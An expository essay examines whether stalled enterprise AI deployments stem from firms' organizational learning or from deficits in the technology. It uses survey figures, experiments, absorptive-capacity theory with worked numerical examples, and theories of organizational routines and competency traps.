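# Why enterprise AI deployments stall: organizational learning or a deficit in the technology

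## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

An enterprise AI deployment puts an artificial intelligence system, bought or built in-house, into a firm's regular work. Many deployments since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 use generative AI, models that write text, code or other material on request. Newer versions also work as agents, carrying out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision. Corporate use has grown quickly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the volume of output ChatGPT produced for enterprise customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues are OpenAI staff and academics under contract to the company, and they used its own records. But many firms run a trial and go no further, and others put a system into daily use and cannot point to any improvement in revenue,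 cost or output.

The organizational-learning explanation is that using the technology requires knowledge, routines and a willingness to revise assumptions, and deployments stall because firms lack one or more of these. The technology-deficit explanation is that deployments stall because AI systems lack abilities the work requires, such as reliability or learning on the job. Which explanation is right matters in practice, as Costa (2026) points out in *The Deployment Wall*, drawing on experience as a consultant at the services firm HCLTech. A firm does well to wait for better models if current ones are too weak, but waiting is its most expensive option if the firm itself is the obstacle.

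### What counts as a stall

A deployment has four stages. In evaluation, a firm decides whether to try a tool. In a pilot, a limited group uses it on real work. In production, it becomes part of its intended users' routine work. In the last stage, the firm gets a measurable return, meaning an improvement in revenue, cost or output that it can trace to the tool. A deployment has stalled if the firm pilots a tool and then abandons it, never brings it into routine use, or uses it routinely without a measurable return. A tool that a firm evaluated and declined has not stalled, and neither has a pilot that is still on schedule. The definition also excludes employees' private use of chatbots, which can be heavy. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the MIT project NANDA on research done between January and June 2025, found workers regularly using personal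 AI tools at over 90% of the companies surveyed, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription.

Published failure rates run from about a fifth to 95%, and much of that range comes from what the researchers chose to count. In the report behind the well-known 95% figure, 60% of organizations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% includes the 40% of organizations that never evaluated such a tool. The definition of a stall covers only organizations that ran a pilot, and 75% of those failed to implement the tool. For general chatbots the three shares were 80%, 50% and 40%, so only one in five of the organizations that piloted a chatbot failed to implement it.

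Writers also disagree about which stage the 5% refers to. Challapally and colleagues describe it in their summary as the share that reached production, but a note to their chart also requires that users or executives reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. *The Three-Ring Architecture* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, says 95% of initiatives fail to reach production, whereas Costa says 95% of pilots have no measurable effect on profit. A tool in daily use with no visible gain would therefore count as a success under the first definition but a failure under the second. The older claim that 80% of AI projects fail, as it circulates, doesn't specify a stage. The research institute RAND cited that number from other research, according to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*

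Failure rates also depend on whether they count companies or projects. S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 professionals in North America and Europe and reported in May 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production. Respondents also said that their organizations scrapped an average of 46% of projects between proof of concept and broad adoption. A company that scraps 49% of its projects isn't counted in the 42%, but it raises the 46% average. A year later, the same research group asked about returns. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that respondents classed 37% of the initiatives they had launched in the past year as live and delivering value, and judged 46% to be on track for a positive return within twelve months. The other 63% have not necessarily stalled, since some may have launched too recently to deliver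 value. The responses were collected before 28 January 2026, when Hanselman and Johnston (2026) discussed them on the podcast *Agentic AI Use Cases*. According to the podcast's summary, most projects are delivering value, which is consistent with the 37% only if projects in limited deployment also count.

Surveys can also count failures after launch. In a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by the communications company Sinch, 74% of the enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent already in use, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. A firm that withdrew one agent and kept ten working ones and a firm that gave up altogether are counted the same. The top reason respondents gave was exposure of customer data, followed by hallucination (the model stating falsehoods) or risk to the brand. Knowing the stage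 at which a project ended is not enough to tell why it ended. A compliance department might stop a project because the firm is slow to adapt or because the system is making errors.

### The two accounts at their strongest

The organizational-learning account starts from the fact that competing firms can buy the same models. Costa observes that the leading models score almost alike on public tests, so the choice among them seldom decides a project. The outcome depends more on how well the firm connects the model to its data, sets up oversight, redesigns the workflow and gets people to use the result. If 60% of projects survive each of six such steps, fewer than 5% survive them all. McClure and Gerdau (2026), in *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase*, give the example of General Motors, whose design software produced a seat bracket 40% lighter and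 20% stronger than the original. The bracket never went into production because GM had built its supply chain around stamped steel. Of the five root causes of failure that RAND drew from interviews with 65 practitioners, they find that only one, applying AI to problems beyond the state of the art, concerns the limits of the technology. Economists have long observed the same delay with other general-purpose technologies, which pay off only after firms experiment, invest in complements and reorganize, so slow returns should be expected even from an excellent technology.

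The technology-deficit account compares AI systems with new employees. A capable new employee can join a badly run office, learn its unwritten rules by asking around and be useful within months, before anyone redesigns the firm. AI systems mostly do not improve on the job in this way. In early 2025 a corporate lawyer told Challapally and colleagues that ChatGPT was excellent for first drafts but did not retain clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes, so she did not use it for sensitive contracts. If a firm has to clean its data, write down what everybody knows and hire reviewers before a tool works, it is making up for abilities the tool lacks, and calling this a failure to learn puts the blame on the customer. An abandoned pilot also doesn't show that a firm cannot learn, since pilots exist to find out whether something works. Respondents to the survey that De Lima and colleagues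 describe named the accuracy and quality of responses as a limitation of generative AI in 46% of cases, and the share who completely trust outside vendors' models fell from 24% in 2023 to 16% in 2026.

Challapally and colleagues write that the core barrier is learning, by which they mean learning by the tools, while McClure and Gerdau mean learning by the firm. The learner can be the model, which may or may not keep improving from experience after deployment (continual learning). It can be the model's developer, which finds out about the model's abilities, faults and tendencies and makes changes as a result (developer learning). Or it can be the adopting firm, which discovers where the tool is useful and rearranges its work accordingly.

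### Level, spread and trend

"Why do AI deployments stall?" combines three questions: why most deployments stall at a given date (the level question), why some firms succeed with the same tools that fail elsewhere (the spread question), and why success rates change over the years (the trend question). An explanation can answer one of these better than its rival and another worse, as some invented numbers illustrate.

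Suppose a model works well in one out of ten processes where a firm might try it, and a firm succeeds if at least one of its pilots is on such a process. A firm that pilots one process at random succeeds 10% of the time, while a firm that pilots five succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The whole gap comes from how widely the firms search, so the organizational-learning account better explains the differences between firms. If a better model then works in half of all processes, the success rates rise to 50% and 97%, though neither firm has learned anything, so the technology-deficit account better explains the improvement over time.

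The level is harder to divide between the two explanations. For the firm with one pilot and the weak model, wider search alone adds 31 percentage points and the better model alone adds 40, but the two together add 87, which is more than the 71 points the separate gains sum to. In such a case, no single percentage of stalls can be attributed to the technology. We can only ask what would happen if the technology, or the firm, were different.

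Costa argues that because frontier models are now broadly available, differences in outcomes must come from differences in absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. This is a reasonable explanation of the spread, if one leaves room for luck and for differences in the work itself. But it does not support Costa's conclusion about the level, that the barrier to enterprise AI is deployment rather than intelligence. In the invented example, every difference between firms is organizational, yet a better model would still prevent many of the failures. Costa does allow that model quality may matter more for very small organizations with simple data and few compliance duties.

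Trends in abandonment can mislead because the mix of projects changes. S&P Global found that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. Abandonment rose while models improved, which seems to count against the technology-deficit explanation. But S&P Global suspects that firms had rushed into generative AI, and a rush brings in weak ideas that nobody would have piloted in 2023. The 42% also can't be compared with the 37% of initiatives that were live in the following survey, because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of projects.

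### Three comparisons that separate the accounts

Surveys of failure alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict many failures. Their predictions differ when one factor is held constant.

| Comparison | If the organizational-learning account is right | If the technology-deficit account is right | Question it bears on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same technology in different firms | Large differences in results, in line with firms' knowledge and routines; teaching a firm where to use the tool raises its success | Small differences, or differences that follow the kind of work; teaching helps little | Spread |
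| Better technology in the same setting | Little gain until the firm reorganizes; gains depend on time since adoption | Gains soon after a better model arrives, in most firms at once, without reorganization | Trend |
| Technology tested with no firm around it | High scores on the kinds of work where deployments stall | Low scores on that work, with the faults that firms complain of | Level |

The best way to compare firms that have the same technology is to run an experiment. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran one with 515 startups in *Mapping AI into Production*. All of the startups received model access, credits and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganized around AI, and that group earned 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. Kim, Kim and Koning attribute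 the difference to the mapping problem, the difficulty of finding where in a firm's production process AI creates value. Without random assignment, the comparison is much weaker. Chatterji and colleagues find that the public companies using ChatGPT most intensively tend to have higher revenue per employee, but those companies may well have been ahead before they bought it. No experiment of this kind can show how many failures a better model would have prevented, because all the firms have the same model.

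Software development offers the longest record of what happens when the technology improves and the setting stays the same. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub from 2022 to 2026, through autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. Adopting each generation on top of the last raised commits (saved batches of code changes) by 40%, then 140%, then 180%. Releases, the packaged versions of a project, rose by only 30% with all three. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process, such as reviewing changes, which fits the organizational-learning account. But people may still review the code because the agents do not yet write it well enough to go without review, which would fit the technology-deficit account.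 The study leaves this open, and how far the bottleneck loosens depends partly on whether future tools write better code.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because users gain experience while the tools improve, but the timing of gains can help. If gains come from a firm's own learning, their timing should depend on when the firm adopted the tools, whereas gains from better models should appear at the same time in firms that adopted at different times. Chatterji and colleagues saw the latter pattern in early 2026, when use of ChatGPT accelerated at the same time in every group of adopters, and they concluded that the cause was something affecting customers broadly. That could be the technology or some other shared event, such as a change in what managers expected of their staff. The finding is also about use, and firms can use AI heavily without getting a return.

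Testing AI outside a firm removes the colleagues, old software and approval procedures, so a failure there cannot be blamed on a disorganized customer. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of whole work projects that an AI system completes. The best system completed 2.5% when the index appeared in late 2025, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These low scores favor the technology-deficit explanation for that kind of work, though conclusions based on them become outdated within months. High scores would be weaker evidence. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review of this index and two similar ones for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) judged the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole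 job. Low scores are also limited evidence, because the index requires complete automation and firms seldom do. De Lima and colleagues put the share of AI projects that aim at full autonomy at 22%, and a tool that cannot finish a project alone may still save time for a person who can.

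## Theory: absorptive capacity

Costa attributes the different results of firms with the same models to absorptive capacity, a concept from studies of research and development (R&D) in American manufacturing. Economists had thought of R&D as a way to produce new knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that it also makes a firm better at learning from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, then explained how this ability develops inside an organization. Development economists had already used the phrase for a different idea about investment, and Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, believe Cohen and Levinthal were the first to apply it to individual firms. In the twenty years after Cohen and Levinthal's papers, more than 10,000 papers, chapters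 and books cited the concept, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*.

### How a firm learns from outside

Cohen and Levinthal begin with how individuals learn. Memory works by association, so people take in a new idea more easily when they can attach it to something they know. In an experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Brief exposure to a subject does little, since skill at solving a kind of problem builds up over many attempts. When nobody knows where the next useful idea will come from, a person with a varied background is more likely to see its use.

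A firm needs this prior related knowledge to recognize the value of something outside the firm, assimilate it and apply it commercially. For example, an insurer might consider using a language model to draft claims letters. Someone has to see that the model could do this, the claims staff have to learn where its drafts go wrong, and the insurer then has to change how it handles claims. Clever employees are not enough for the last step, which is one reason a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities.

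Absorptive capacity depends heavily on how knowledge travels inside the firm. When a technology is far from what most staff know, a few people tend to become gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues. The colleagues still need enough background to understand the explanations. A central gatekeeper also works badly when a technology changes quickly and nobody can tell in advance which department has the best use for it. In such cases, Cohen and Levinthal advise exposing a broad range of employees to outside developments. Generative AI meets both conditions, so their advice counts against leaving it to one central team. Figures from the consulting firm BCG, cited by McClure and Gerdau, are consistent with this. IT departments generate 7% of the value that firms get from AI, while core functions such as operations, sales and R&D generate 62%.

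Departments need some knowledge in common, or they cannot work together. But if everyone knows the same things, the firm loses touch with ideas from elsewhere and may end up rejecting whatever it did not invent. Cohen and Levinthal think this may explain why, in a study of 50 R&D project groups, groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had been together. They recommend partial overlap in knowledge, citing Japanese companies that rotated research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time.

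Cohen and Levinthal think that hiring staff or consultants can only partly fill a firm's gaps in expertise when the new knowledge has to fit with the firm's other activities. The people who make it fit must know both the technology and the firm's own procedures, needs and outside relationships. Much of this knowledge about the firm is tacit, or unwritten, and newcomers learn it only by working there. Firms therefore take a long time to integrate new technical staff, especially those who develop products and processes. For example, an insurer that hires machine-learning engineers must still wait for them to learn how it handles claims.

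Absorptive capacity is also path dependent, meaning that what a firm can learn now depends on what it learned earlier. Knowledge accumulates, so a late starter must invest more to reach a given level. Expertise also shapes expectations, so a firm without it may miss the early signs that a technology is becoming valuable, see no reason to invest, and stay ignorant. Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field never catches up, however valuable the field becomes. This can happen even when each decision not to invest is sensible given what the firm knows. The mechanism resembles the competency trap, in which practice with an inferior method keeps a firm from learning a better one.

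Lockout could keep a firm that dropped a pilot in 2024 and dissolved its team from noticing that newer models can do what the old one could not. A complete failure to recognize generative AI seems less likely at large firms today, given how many of their employees use chatbots privately. If low capacity causes stalls, it probably does so mostly at the steps after recognition.

### The formula

In the 1989 paper Cohen and Levinthal expressed the idea as an equation, which Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, a paper for a course at MIT, restates in full:

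z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

- z is what the firm adds to its stock of knowledge in a given period.
- M is the firm's own investment in creating knowledge.
- Mⱼ is the investment of a rival firm j, and Σ adds up the investments of all rivals.
- θ, between 0 and 1, is the share of rivals' knowledge that leaks out where others can learn from it.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities.
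- γ, between 0 and 1, is the firm's absorptive capacity: the share of available outside knowledge that it can assimilate and use.

M adds to z directly and also through γ, which rises with M at a diminishing rate. A firm with γ = 0 learns only from its own research. Earnings also rise with knowledge at a diminishing rate, so profit does not grow in proportion to z. M originally stood for R&D spending, but Dreyfus argues that the equation also covers investment in market research, production processes and the organization of the firm, which is closer to what adopting AI requires.

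If a new AI model counts as outside knowledge worth T = 100 and nothing leaks from rivals, so θΣMⱼ = 0, the equation gives a firm with M = 10 and γ = 0.5 a total of 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. A firm with M = 2 and γ = 0.1 gets 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12. If a model twice as good then comes out, with T = 200, the stronger firm gets 110 and the weaker one 22. Both firms benefit without having learned anything about how to use AI, but the gap between them grows from 48 to 88.

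The amount a firm absorbs is its capacity multiplied by what the model offers, so the blame for a stall often cannot be divided between the two in percentages. Suppose a deployment succeeds only if the firm absorbs at least 40 units. The weaker firm has a capacity of 0.1 and a model that offers 100 units, so it absorbs 10 and stalls. It would succeed if its capacity rose to 0.4 or if the model were four times as good. It would also succeed if both doubled, since 0.2 × 200 = 40, but doubling only one would leave it at 20.

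Some stalls do have a single cause under the equation, and only the technology can make success impossible for every firm at once. If a model is worth only 30 for a given kind of work, no firm can absorb 40 from it, because γ cannot exceed 1. Every deployment on that work will stall, however well it is managed. T has no such ceiling, so a good enough model would succeed at any firm whose capacity is above zero.

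The technology may also change γ itself. In the full model, capacity depends on M and on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn. Cohen and Levinthal noted that when using outside knowledge takes no expertise, a firm's own R&D makes no difference to its capacity. They expected innovations built into equipment, such as "user friendly" computers, to spread faster than ones that demand skill from the user. An AI system that learned a firm's unwritten rules by itself would have the same effect. If it raised the weaker firm's γ from 0.1 to 0.5, the firm would get 52 instead of 12 without any effort to learn. An observer might then conclude that the firm had become better at absorbing technology, though only the product had changed. The technology-deficit account is therefore compatible with the equation, since it amounts to the claim that T is small or that current systems are needlessly hard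 to absorb.

Whether a firm should wait for better models depends on which of these improvements is coming. *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001) uses a version of the theory in which capacity equals aM/(1 + aM), a simple curve with diminishing returns, where a measures how efficiently research builds capacity. With a = 0.1, a firm that raises M from 2 to 4 gains about 14 units of knowledge when T = 100, and about 26 when T = 200. Better models of this kind make it more worthwhile to build capacity, so a firm that expects them has a reason to start early. But if the next model needs much less expertise from its user, the firm may have spent money learning to work around faults that are about to disappear.

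Aghion and Jaravel (2015) conclude in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that countries near the technological frontier benefit from new knowledge, while those with little absorptive capacity cannot use it and fall further behind. When capacity is very low, they add, more outside knowledge may not even increase the incentive to catch up. The same could hold for firms, although firms can buy a finished product and countries mostly have to develop their own economies.

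Other economists have objected to details of the model. Leahy and Neary find it unsatisfactory that γ depends only on the firm's own R&D and not on how much outside knowledge there is. A firm that can absorb half of 100 units can then absorb half of 1,000, which seems too optimistic for a small IT department facing a new AI model every few months. They describe an alternative by Kamien and Zang in which a firm's use of outside knowledge grows more slowly than the supply. At medium difficulty, doubling the supply would raise the stronger firm's 50 units to about 71 instead of 100. Capacity and technology still multiply under this alternative. Grünfeld disputes the prediction that absorptive capacity encourages R&D. If rivals learn more from a firm's research, they have less reason to do their own, which leaves less for the firm to learn from. His objection matters little here, because it concerns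 research that leaks between rivals, and firms buy their AI models from outside the industry.

### What the first test found

Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of absorptive capacity. They reasoned that if firms do R&D partly to learn, they should do more of it where learning is hard and there is much to learn. They used data on R&D spending as a percentage of sales from 1975 to 1977 for 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms in 151 lines of business. In a separate survey, managers of R&D laboratories had rated how relevant eleven fields of science were to progress in their industry, and how important outside sources such as universities and suppliers were. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that because basic science isn't tailored to a firm's needs, it is harder for the firm to use than applied science.

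The results mostly matched the predictions. In one of the three statistical methods, each extra point on the seven-point scale for a basic science was associated with R&D spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales, while an extra point for an applied science was associated with spending that was lower by 0.08% of sales. The difference was statistically significant in all three methods. Computer science, which Cohen and Levinthal classed as applied, resembled a basic science in the data, and they suggest that the field moved so fast that firms needed more research to keep up. As predicted, the link between outside sources and R&D was strongest for universities, followed by government laboratories, suppliers of materials and suppliers of equipment, although not every step in this ranking was significant. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms did more R&D where more of their knowledge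 leaked to rivals, the opposite of what economists had traditionally predicted, though with one method the result was just short of significance.

An AI model's place in that ranking is unclear. A firm buys it from a supplier, like a machine, which suggests that the firm's own expertise should matter little. But most models are general-purpose, and nobody has fitted them to the buyer's work, which makes them more like university research. In the startup experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning, lessons on where to use AI raised revenue, which supports the second comparison.

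The 1990 test shows that R&D spending responds to how hard learning is, a narrower claim than those the theory is now used to support. Cohen and Levinthal did not follow firms to see whether those with more R&D succeeded more often with a new technology. Later studies came closer. Leahy and Neary list supporting evidence from industries in several rich countries, from individual firms and from a case study of pharmaceutical companies. They also cite research in which local firms learned most from foreign-owned firms when the technological gap between them was small, as expected if learning requires related knowledge. None of this evidence involves generative AI.

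### Potential and realized capacity

Zahra and George proposed in 2002 that absorptive capacity has two parts. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and assimilate outside knowledge, and realized capacity is the ability to transform and use it (summarized in Pedota, 2026, *Minds and machines*). A firm can have plenty of potential capacity and little realized capacity. The distinction suits AI projects because running a pilot mainly takes potential capacity, whereas moving into production takes realized capacity. To move into production, the firm has to change its routines, the repeated patterns of action in which it stores much of its know-how. An insurer whose staff understand the model but whose claims process stays the same has only potential capacity.

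Todorova and Durisin (2007) revised the sequence, arguing that transforming knowledge need not come after assimilating it, and that employees may have to change how they think as well as what they know. Song and colleagues (2018) divided absorptive capacity into a firm's search effort, its existing knowledge, and its processes for sharing what people learn. Pedota builds on their scheme, which also makes absorptive capacity easier to measure.

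### The circularity objection

According to Pedota, works including Lane, Koka and Pathak's 2006 review criticize the concept of absorptive capacity for opacity and reification, which means treating an abstract idea as if it were an object. A related danger is circular reasoning. If someone infers from a stalled deployment that the firm has low absorptive capacity, and then uses low capacity to explain the stall, the explanation can never be wrong and so explains nothing.

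A firm's capacity can't be calculated from its investment and outcome alone, because the equation also includes the model's worth to the firm. Suppose a firm invested 2 and ended up with 12. If the model is worth 100 to the firm, the firm's capacity is 0.1. If the model is worth only 20 for the firm's kind of work, the firm's capacity is 0.5, as high as the stronger firm's in the earlier example. Whether an observer sees a weak firm or a capable firm with a weak tool will therefore depend on how powerful they already believe AI to be.

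Comparing firms removes part of the ambiguity. In the example, the stronger firm got 50 units from the model and the weaker one got 10, so the stronger firm has five times the capacity whatever T is, as long as T is the same for both. But a model may be worth far more to a software company than to a builder, which would make the software company look more absorptive than it is.

Costa comes close to circular reasoning when he writes that capacity "must" explain the differences in outcomes, since that makes absorptive capacity a name for whatever the models do not explain. Some findings that McClure and Gerdau collect show how easily the theory can accommodate evidence that seems to contradict it. In a survey of 2,525 decision-makers, firms with experience of AI reported more problems with technical fit and regulation than newcomers did. If capacity accumulates, experience should reduce such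 problems. McClure and Gerdau conclude that experience reveals deeper problems, which may be right, since experienced firms attempt harder projects and know better what to look for. But if experienced firms had reported fewer problems, that would also have counted as evidence for organizational learning.

To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher has to measure absorptive capacity independently of the deployment's outcome, ideally before the deployment starts. The literature contains several candidate measures.

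| Part of absorptive capacity | What a researcher could measure beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | R&D as a share of sales, or spending on technical training | Many firms do no formal R&D; 24% of the firms in the 1990 study did none in at least one year |
| Knowledge base | Staff experience with related technology; managers who understand both the business and its IT | Well-run firms score higher and might succeed for other reasons |
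| Data | How much usable data the firm holds on its own work | Good data also helps the AI directly, so it is not purely a measure of the firm's learning |
| Processes | Rotation of staff between departments; how often departments work together | Managers' own answers may be flattering, or sour after a failure |

Cohen and Levinthal observed that personal computers at first spread faster among consumers and firms that had used larger computers. A researcher could have measured that experience before personal computers arrived, and prior digital investment can serve as a similar measure for AI. Using separate data for a firm's absorptive capacity and for the outside research available to it also helps. Leahy and Neary single out a 1998 study by Wakelin as perhaps the most persuasive evidence for the theory. Wakelin used one data set to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators,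 and another to measure the R&D around them. The innovators' exports responded more to other firms' research. Random assignment, as in the startup experiment, is better than either approach.

### Applying the theory to AI

Much of the recent writing that blames stalled AI projects on the organization relies on other people's findings. Costa draws on his consulting work and on published surveys, acknowledges that his own observations are not a systematic sample, and labels several of his charts illustrative. His main practical tool scores the platforms on which firms run AI from 0 to 12. A platform gains points for handling six sources of friction that the buyer would otherwise have to handle: data, access rights, security, governance, change management and cost. A buyer can calculate the score before committing, which avoids circularity, but it measures the platform rather than the firm.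 Costa himself expects the barriers to shrink as platforms take over more of this work. If they do, part of what he calls an organizational problem will have had a technical solution. He offers six propositions for others to test. McClure and Gerdau likewise base their case on 20 published sources and collect no new data.

After a structured survey of the literature, Pedota interviewed experts at eight firms that put AI at the center of their business. Cohen and Levinthal derived absorptive capacity from human memory and conversation, and Pedota challenges a basic assumption researchers have made ever since, that only humans learn. AI systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, without linking new ideas to old ones as a person does. Pedota argues that firms now have both human and AI learners, and that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on how well the two work together.

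AI changes each part of absorptive capacity. Searching for outside knowledge now includes gathering data for the AI. The firm's store of knowledge includes its accumulated data and its employees' understanding of AI. Both build up slowly, so a firm that kept poor records for ten years starts behind. The firm also needs ways to move knowledge between people and machines, for example by turning the unwritten know-how of experienced staff into something an AI system can use. Pedota reports that AI can improve every stage of absorption, but only in firms that already know something about AI.

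Pedota's second learner is easier to find in a firm that trains models on its own data than in one that subscribes to a chatbot, because a purchased model has done most of its learning before it arrives. Unless the model keeps improving from use, or someone feeds the firm's knowledge into it, only the employees absorb knowledge. In that case, the old theory still describes the firm reasonably well, and the missing second learner is the deficit that proponents of the technology-deficit account point to. Pedota's evidence doesn't show how often this happens. He interviewed people at firms that had made AI their main business, which are the least likely to have stalled, and he had completed the study by April 2026, before the current models came out.

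## Theory: routines and the two kinds of learning

Absorptive capacity explains little about why an insurer whose staff understand a language model might still handle claims as before. Organization theorists look for the explanation in routines, the patterns of action that several people carry out together. Much of their work builds on *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which the economists Nelson and Winter rejected the textbook picture of a firm as a manager choosing the best method from a known list.

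### Routines as memory

Nelson and Winter argued that employees hold most of a firm's know-how in their memories, with some of it kept in manuals and files. Employees' knowledge stays fresh because they use it every day, so a firm keeps its know-how largely by using it. Knowing a job also means knowing when to do each part of it. An assembly worker takes the arrival of a half-built car as the signal to fit a particular part. A crane operator has to read a colleague's hand signal for "down a little more", which works only if both of them have learned it. A firm's know-how therefore lies partly in the connections between people, and much of it is tacit.

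This explains how a tool can work in one place and fail in another. Nelson and Winter repeat a story from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched an imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary. For a year it failed to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany. The machine alone cannot account for the difference, though the story doesn't establish what the Hungarian plant lacked.

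Moving an AI system from pilot to production involves the same kind of copying. Nelson and Winter describe replication as slow and costly even for a firm that already runs the routine, because people at the new site must learn the signals and its staff and equipment are never quite the same. Suppose a claims office gets good results from a drafting tool because two of its handlers have learned which drafts to distrust. A second office that receives the software without those two handlers lacks part of what made the pilot work.

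The memory theory also gives some support to the technology-deficit account. If know-how lasts only through use, a system that retains nothing from use cannot hold its share of the know-how in a routine, and people must keep supplying what it lacks. Nelson and Winter allow in a footnote that a complex machine, as well as people, may hold something like tacit knowledge, since it gets the job done although nobody can explain how.

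### Routines as truces

People also have to be willing to do their part, and their interests differ. Nelson and Winter therefore describe a routine as a truce as well as a memory. Over time, supervisors and staff settle on usual amounts of work, checking and grumbling, and much of this departs from the official rules. The working day may officially run from nine to five while little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Everyone plans around this, so a few people suddenly keeping to the official hours could upset the arrangement.

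Because most of the terms are unwritten, people examine any new initiative for what it implies about their own position. An employee may drop a sensible proposal because colleagues would see it as a provocation. As a result, changes that look "obvious" and "easy" to an outsider may be impossible inside the firm.

At the insurer, a drafting tool that logs how long each letter takes would give supervisors a measure they have never had. The claims handlers, who until now set their own pace, might have no objection to the drafts and still have good reason to slow the project down. Instead of saying so, they would probably ask for another accuracy review, and the project's record would show a quality problem. This makes the reasons people report for a stall hard to interpret. When respondents in De Lima and colleagues' survey complained of accuracy and quality, some may have been describing faults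 in the system and others raising a convenient objection, and both may be true of the same project.

Resistance of this kind can be sensible. Nelson and Winter point out that nobody in a complex organization understands the whole of it, so a change that looks like an improvement in one part can do damage in another. They compare such changes to biological mutations, which are harmful on average, and conclude that surviving firms tend to have controls that block good changes along with bad ones. They also limit the theory to organizations that provide much the same goods or services over long periods. It fits research laboratories and consulting firms less well, because their main work is producing change.

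### The routine in principle and the routine as performed

Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, distinguish two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they say "this is how we process a claim". The performative aspect is what particular people do on a particular day, including the adjustments the case requires.

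An AI system usually receives a written version of a routine but has to work in the routine as staff carry it out. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, August 2026) gives the example of a customer service policy that tells staff to show empathy to an upset customer before discussing a solution. Experienced staff know that this infuriates a customer who only wants to hear the amount of the refund, but nobody wrote the exception down. When a system follows the policy and makes this mistake, staff blame its lack of common sense. Instructions about when to involve a person can also be too vague. "Pass complex cases to a human" leaves the system to guess what counts as complex, but it can follow "pass the case on if you cannot tell whether the customer wants acknowledgment or a remedy."

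Li and Zhao blame both organizations and, separately, the limits of the models. They also cite a study from before ChatGPT of a hospital where several AI tools had strong accuracy scores but disappointed until managers noticed how much of the experts' practical know-how the scores left out. This weakens the third comparison, which tests a technology outside any firm, because a test based on the written version of a job can miss the part where a deployment fails. Li and Zhao propose recording exceptions by comparing cases where a rule worked with cases where it did not, but this method still needs testing in firms.

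The gap between a routine in principle and in performance also lets the routine change from within. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) describes routines that participants altered in response to the results of the previous round. Employees who quietly use a private chatbot for part of their work may be changing their routines in the same way, even while the official deployment in their department stalls.

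### The competency trap

A firm can also keep an old routine because people there have become good at it. Levitt and March (1988), in their review *Organizational Learning*, describe two kinds of learning that happen at once, in which a firm learns which routine to use and gets better at the one it already uses. In a competency trap, the familiar routine performs better only because people have practiced it more, and the firm never practices the superior routine enough to get better results from it.

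Suppose an old process produces 100 units of work a week. A new AI process produces 70 in its first week, and its weekly output rises by 5 units each week as people learn to use it.

| Week | Old process | AI process | Difference that week | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | −30 | −30 |
| 4 | 100 | 85 | −15 | −90 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −105 |
| 10 | 100 | 115 | +15 | −75 |
| 13 | 100 | 130 | +30 | 0 |

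A manager who reviews the pilot at week 4 compares 85 with 100 and cancels it. The comparison is accurate, but by then the firm has lost 90 of the 105 units it would lose while learning, and it would have lost only 15 more over the next two weeks. The two processes would have been level at week 7, and the firm would have recovered its whole loss by the end of week 13. Economists call a similar dip and recovery in measured productivity the productivity J-curve.

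Cancelling also makes the next attempt harder. If further practice raises the old process to 105, a second pilot on the same learning curve doesn't match it until week 8 and doesn't recover its losses until week 15. March argued similarly in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that the more competent people become at existing procedures, the less attractive it is to experiment with others.

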